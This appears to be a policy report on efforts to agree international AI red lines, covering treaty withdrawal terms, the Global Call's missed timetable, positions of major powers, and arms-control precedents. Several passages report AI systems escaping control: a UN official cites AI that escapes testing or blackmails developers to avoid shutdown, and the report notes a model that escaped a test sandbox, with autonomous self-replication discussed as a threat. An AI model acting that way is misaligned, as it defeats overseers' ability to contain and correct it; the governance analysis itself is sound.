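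Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up, and the members need time to leave and stay ahead of it. It is shorter than about 72% of the notice periods in a study of 86 agreements, though slightly longer than the NPT's. (The survey gives the NPT's as six months, but Article X says three.)

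The scenario gives too little weight to the danger from a member that leaves. North Korea took more than three and a half years after withdrawing to test a nuclear weapon, because it had to produce the plutonium and build the bomb. A country with a data centre of 100,000 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in the draft superintelligence treaty, in under three hours. It could prepare the code and data during the four-month notice period without breaking the cap. The other members would have those four months to persuade it to stay, and almost no time to act once it left.

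Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless the other parties keep renewing a digital key, so a state that left or cheated could no longer use them. Finke assumes that no such system exists yet and expects states to comply mainly to protect their reputations. In that case, a strict exit clause might do harm, because a government that felt trapped could cheat in secret instead of giving notice that it was leaving.

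Red lines on capability would need different terms from a computing cap. The paper suggests that a ban on systems able to replicate on their own might not need a test for when to relax it, because it addresses the danger directly, whereas computing power is only a proxy. But nobody has yet defined such abilities in a way that a determined developer could not get round. Even a permanent ban would need a rule on withdrawal. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, the Vienna Convention generally allows a state to leave only if the parties meant to permit it, the nature of the treaty implies it, or all the others consent.

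## Getting governments to agree

Exit terms matter only after states have joined, and no state has yet joined an agreement on AI red lines. The Global Call asked governments to reach one by the end of 2026. In early December 2026, they had not begun to negotiate it.

### The campaign's timetable

*Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggested several routes to an agreement, in the hope that the early ones would prepare the ground for the later ones.

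| Proposed step | Target date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing countries raise red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | None | G7 leaders promised action on AI-generated child abuse images only |
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | None | Briefs planned or published on other subjects |
| States endorse first red lines at the AI summit in India | February 2026 | A declaration without red lines |
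| The UN dialogue in Geneva lists red lines in an outcome document | July 2026 | A debate, with a second session due in May 2027 |
| The General Assembly takes up a resolution inviting negotiations | End of 2026 | No public sign of one |
| Willing ministers launch negotiations on a treaty | End of 2026 | 32 states want more oversight but have launched no negotiations |

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi summit's closing declaration, which promoted voluntary cooperation and set no red lines. The organisers' record of progress lists a workshop they held during the summit but no endorsements from states.

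*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Geneva dialogue as the first AI forum to seat all 193 UN members alongside companies, academics and civil society. It reports no list of red lines among the dialogue's results. The UN had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, in which governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This difference probably explains much of the outcome, since a country with few AI specialists and little computing power has more urgent needs than a limit on models it cannot build.

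Two supporters of the Global Call co-chair the scientific panel: Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, and Maria Ressa, who launched it. But they deliberately kept policy recommendations out of the panel's first report in July, arguing that recommendations would politicise its evidence. The panel planned shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and in November it published one on building capacity. The co-chairs' caution is understandable, because governments would trust the panel less if it campaigned.

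At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) attributes this count to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies. On 20 November, Gill cited two calls signed by groups of states as signs of momentum behind AI safety, but he did not name a resolution. A government could still submit a draft resolution before the end of the year. This would technically meet the organisers' request even if the draft never came to a vote, because they asked only that someone initiate a resolution.

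The organisers also overstate their progress. They have held six workshops in five countries and talked to diplomats from more than twenty, which is a respectable record for a campaign. But they list Pope Francis and the US vice president, JD Vance, among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails since the launch. Francis died five months before the launch, and Vance's government opposes such guardrails.

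### Thirty-two governments ask for oversight

On 7 September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains to set red lines. He said that an AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

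Türk's test concerns behaviour, so an investigator with access to a developer's logs could apply it. By that test, at least one company has already built a system that is too powerful, because OpenAI confirmed in July that one of its models had escaped from a test sandbox and reached Hugging Face. Türk cannot force states to act, but he sensibly addressed those in the supply chain. These include the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

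Two weeks later, the Dutch government published a call from leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission, listing the leaders of Norway and Finland first. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that they want mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider creating an international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. By 20 November, 32 states supported the call.

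Of the texts that governments signed in 2026, this is probably the closest to what the Global Call's signatories wanted, since it mentions both thresholds and verification. But it specifies no threshold and contains only a request that states consider the body. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed it when it was published.

These absences matter because computing power is so concentrated. According to the UN panel's July report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Even if every other country signed, the coalition would cover only about a tenth of that computing power.

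*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* discusses the policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that middle powers cannot bind the United States and should concentrate on how people use AI within their own borders. They do have some influence as customers. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants governments that buy an AI company's models to require the power to cut them off in an emergency. A small state could demand this in a contract without waiting for a treaty, although it would not help against a model that anyone can download. Emmanuel Macron wants access to markets to depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Declaration, which he says 18 heads of state and government have signed.

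The United Kingdom may be the next to try. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

On 19 November, Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) quotes him as then saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He added that the United States would not allow anything that controlled or stifled the technology.

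Trump had signed the voluntary White House Accord seven weeks earlier, so he objects to compulsory safeguards rather than to all safeguards. In June he had issued an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to new models before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The 32 states want mandatory testing, so the United States, the largest AI power, currently rejects their main demand.

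At the same meeting, Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). This sounds much closer to the red lines campaign, but it did not require Xi to give anything up, and a government that supports cooperation in general may still refuse inspectors. On the economy, he urged countries to adopt AI more widely. China has also stayed out of both the Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Declaration.

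China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring AI-driven growth. There are now three groups of about thirty countries, one for oversight, one around China and one around the United States. Only the oversight group has a proposal to verify compliance, and it includes neither China nor the United States.

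### What Guterres asked for in Bridgetown

In September, António Guterres warned the world's AI competitors against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", as Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown that the UN and Barbados co-hosted, he asked states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks.

allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what he wants in it, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot carry these out alone. The list contains no prohibitions. Gill had told reporters beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, but something that countries could use to build their own safety systems.

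The Global Call asked for enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Fourteen months later, the UN Secretary-General asked for a non-binding framework by late 2027. He leaves office at the end of December, so he will not be there to press for it.

The organisers planned no negotiated outcome for the summit, so it was never going to produce a ban. They also left out military uses of AI. The United States sent a senior diplomat. Xinhua reports that the closing Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, and that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for those countries to share. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

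Meeting governments' requests for chips and training could help persuade them to accept red lines. Under the NPT, countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. The Montreal Protocol came with a fund for poorer members. An AI agreement might similarly offer computing power and access to testing in return for accepting limits. Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call proposes such an exchange.

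### How good the precedents are

The Global Call answers doubts about feasibility by listing eight past agreements of very different kinds.

| Agreement | Year agreed | Binding on members | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Yes | IAEA inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Yes | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Yes | Members report, and scientists measure the air |
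| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Yes | OPCW inspectors |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | Yes | Members report on themselves |
| UN Declaration on Human Cloning | 2005 | No | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | Yes | IAEA inspectors, for members' nuclear material |
| High Seas Treaty | 2023 | Yes | Members report on themselves |

Three of the eight treaties use international inspectors. The NPT lets five states keep their nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the only treaty under which the largest owners of a weapon agreed to give it up with inspectors checking, and it took more than a decade to negotiate. The High Seas Treaty, which covers conservation in international waters and doesn't ban a dangerous technology, took nearly two decades.

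The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can sometimes do without inspectors. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was again producing CFC-11, a banned chemical. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Scientists could not monitor an AI treaty this way, because computations leave no such trace.

The cloning declaration is the weakest of the eight. The organisers credit it with establishing "a crucial global norm" against reproductive cloning, the creation of a cloned baby, but it is a General Assembly declaration, which no state has to obey. The way it came about is also a warning to the campaign.

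Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against it. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that the treaty also ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. Neither side gave way, so in 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a declaration asking states to prohibit all human cloning that is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it and continued its research.

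Governments therefore ended up without a treaty even on the points they agreed on, because some of them insisted on including disputed ones. Negotiators of an AI treaty could make the same mistake. A ban on releasing models that copy themselves to other people's computers might attract wide support on its own, but lose that support if some governments insisted on adding limits on automated AI research.

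### Whether public norms lead to treaties

The campaign's best reply is that the public often comes to see something as unacceptable before governments prohibit it by treaty. On this view, the Global Call could still succeed if it misses its deadline.

The usual example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons. It had no inspectors, and some of its most important members weakened it from the start. Scharre and Lamberth note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if another state broke it. Even so, the drafters of the later Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions built on it and referred to it in their texts.

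The 1925 Geneva Protocol's effect on behaviour is harder to establish. The main powers did not use gas against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War, but Italy had used it in the 1930s against Ethiopia, which had also joined the protocol but could not retaliate in kind. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that fear of reprisal restrains armies at war more than disapproval does. The norm also took 47 years to lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which would be too slow to be of much use for AI.

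Scientists who opposed nuclear testing succeeded more quickly. In January 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Other researchers collected baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

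The campaign was only one reason the superpowers agreed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened them both, and they gave up less than it seemed, because they could still develop new weapons by testing underground. Underground tests spread much less fallout, so the treaty still addressed the public's complaint. Each side could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, so they didn't need inspectors.

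The landmine campaign is the most encouraging example for the Global Call because its last stage was short. Campaigners had been working since 1992. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a ban, and 122 states did so 14 months later. The Global Call gave governments a similar amount of time, 15 months.

Landmine campaigners could point to the thousands of people mines killed or maimed each year, while red lines campaigners mostly warn about harm that has not yet happened. The governments behind the mine ban could also go ahead without the United States, Russia and China, because each country that destroyed its mines made its own fields safer. A country that banned AI models that can copy themselves would still be exposed to one that escaped from a server in California or Shenzhen.

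The mine ban has also become less secure. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave it. Governments may keep to a norm only while they think it is safe to do so. In 1139 the Catholic Church, then the highest moral authority in western Europe, banned the use of crossbows and bows against Christians. Scharre and Lamberth call the crossbow ban "a total failure", because rulers who disliked the weapon still hurried to add it to their armies.

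### James Lewis's objection

The news that American researchers had used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria prompted more calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons. In an essay written soon afterwards for CEPA, an American think tank on transatlantic policy, James Lewis considers such calls premature, "an expression of emotion and concern rather than an effective policy proposal".

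Lewis sets three conditions for an agreement. The parties must see the same danger, they must all accept that something has to be done about it, and there must not be too many of them. Nuclear arms control met the first condition because Soviet and American leaders remembered the Second World War and had lived through the missile crisis. Lewis sees nothing comparable today. He thinks China seems to believe it can manage the risks without a pause, and might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He would keep the first talks out of the UN because each additional participant makes agreement harder.

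Lewis also doubts that anyone could write the rules yet. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement to limit missile exports, sets thresholds for range and payload, but he thinks nobody understands AI well enough to set equally durable ones. The inconclusive laboratory trial with novices and the disputes over AI companies' own thresholds support his view.

Other parts of the argument are less convincing. The missile regime is an informal understanding without a treaty, which suggests that states can begin with something modest. The Biological Weapons Convention has no numerical threshold. Lewis would rather amend existing agreements than write a new one for AI, but talks on verifying that convention have been slow, which suggests that amending it would be no easier than writing a new agreement.

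He is also wrong to reassure readers that nobody has used biological weapons except in "a salad bar and a subway car". Japanese forces spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

He says a shared view of the risk must come first. This condition is partly an argument for campaigning, because campaigners can help create that view. The baby teeth, for example, helped persuade parents and politicians that fallout was dangerous. Campaigners have much less influence over whether a president wants to negotiate.

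### What national laws already prohibit

Norms can also come from domestic law. If many countries already banned the same thing, diplomats could copy the common parts into a treaty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* looked for such parts in 19 countries and the European Union, leaving out the United States and China. It found 127 provisions that prohibit something.

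| | Bans on a use | Bans on a capability |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 90 | 24 |
| In binding law | About half | A fifth |
| Name a way to detect breaches | About half | Two-fifths |

The other 13 ban an outcome. No provision sets a level of capability at which it takes effect, so negotiators cannot take a figure for the replication line or the weapons line from national law. Only one of the 127 concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyberattacks. The survey left out defence and national security law, which may contain more such provisions.

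Existing rules on losing control of AI have so little in common that a developer could satisfy one and fail another. Under ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates, AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies when developers should not proceed.

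Enforcement provisions are even more limited. More than half of the prohibitions do not specify how breaches would be detected, and only about eight name a monitor other than the party that has to obey. The omission is most common among absolute bans, 27 of 39 of which include no means of detection. Many of these are in criminal laws or ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing.

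One of the survey's five authors works at The Future Society, which helps to run the Global Call. The survey presents the gaps as a reason to seek international agreement sooner, but also argues that individual countries could fill many of them first. Starting with national laws seems more practical while the largest powers are not negotiating. If twenty countries adopted the same definition of unauthorised replication, negotiators could later copy it into a treaty.

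### The talks on autonomous weapons

The closest test of whether states can negotiate a ban on a kind of AI is the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats have been holding these talks since 2014 under the UN convention on conventional weapons, which produced the ban on blinding lasers, and they decide by consensus.

Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that, after more than ten years of talks, states agreed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people, not machines, remain responsible for using them. States had not agreed on a definition of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted it to cover only "lethal" systems, while most states feared that the word would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property.

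Governments also disagreed about whether a weapon must be able to identify, select and engage targets to meet the definition. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to require all three, partly to keep guided missiles out of the discussion. Others thought that a machine that selects a target has in effect identified it. Bruun and colleagues observe that such technical disputes reflect which weapons each government wants to keep.

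States had similar trouble agreeing on the required human role. Many came to favour "context-appropriate human control and judgment", a phrase that lets the amount of control depend on the circumstances. It probably won support because it is vague. Negotiators would face the same problem in defining the human approval and assistance required by the Beijing red line on replication.

In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an agreement. Before the conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the proposal failed. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.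 Guterres had hoped for a binding treaty in 2026, but that deadline has also been missed.

Supporters of a ban could leave the consensus forum, as landmine campaigners did after similar talks disappointed them. The General Assembly can act by majority vote, and willing states could negotiate on their own. Either route would probably produce a treaty without the main military powers. Most states still preferred the Geneva forum in 2025, although the November result may change some minds.

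The comparison is a little unfair to the AI red lines because armies want autonomous weapons, and some already use them, whereas no government has much to gain from a model that escapes onto other people's computers. But the weapons talks deal with equipment that governments buy and control. A red lines treaty would also have to govern private companies with products in use around the world.

### When arms control works

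Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether arms control succeeds depends on how much states want an agreement and how feasible it is. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Feasibility depends on a clear limit, states' ability to comply, some way to check whether others comply, and the number of states that have to take part. Scharre and Lamberth wrote about weapons and other military uses of AI, but the same questions can be asked of the two red lines.

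| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous replication | Weapons assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little value to governments | No | Mostly, though the skills involved have ordinary uses | Mostly, except to weapons laboratories |
| A clear limit | Still in dispute | Possible for copying to other people's computers | Needs an agreed measure of help |
| States can comply | Yes, if they choose | Only if developers can control their models | Only if safeguards hold |
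| Others can check | Rarely, because the difference is in software | Rarely | Partly, by testing public models |
| Few states needed | No | For now | For now |

The two red lines do better than autonomous weapons on the first condition, which Scharre and Lamberth consider the most important for whether states want an agreement, but compliance is not much easier to check. Weapons assistance also benefits from an old taboo, since prohibitions on poison go back to ancient times. Successful bans tend to build on earlier ones, and replication has none to build on. States also often underestimate a new danger until they see it, as they did with poison gas.

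Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing on its success". States broke binding treaties on gas and bombing in the world wars, and have kept informal agreements such as the Australia Group, whose members restrict exports of chemical and biological weapons technology. This supports campaigners who would accept a political statement before a treaty. But most of the violations happened in wartime, under pressures that a software company does not face. An AI agreement would also need national laws for companies, and a treaty can oblige governments to pass them.

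Reciprocity is harder to transfer to AI. A government that fears gas attacks can threaten to respond with gas, but it would be absurd to respond to an escaped model by releasing another. Its credible threat is to stop observing limits on its own AI development. That might deter a rival that values that restraint, but not one that expects to win the AI race.

Of the conditions for an agreement, the number of states that must join is the most likely to become harder to meet. The United States and China now hold about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them would cover most of the developers that matter. As training becomes cheaper, more countries will be able to build models that cross the same red lines, and each will have to be persuaded. This favours early talks between Washington and Beijing over another meeting of 193 states, but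 those talks depend on a US president who said in November that he would not allow such controls.
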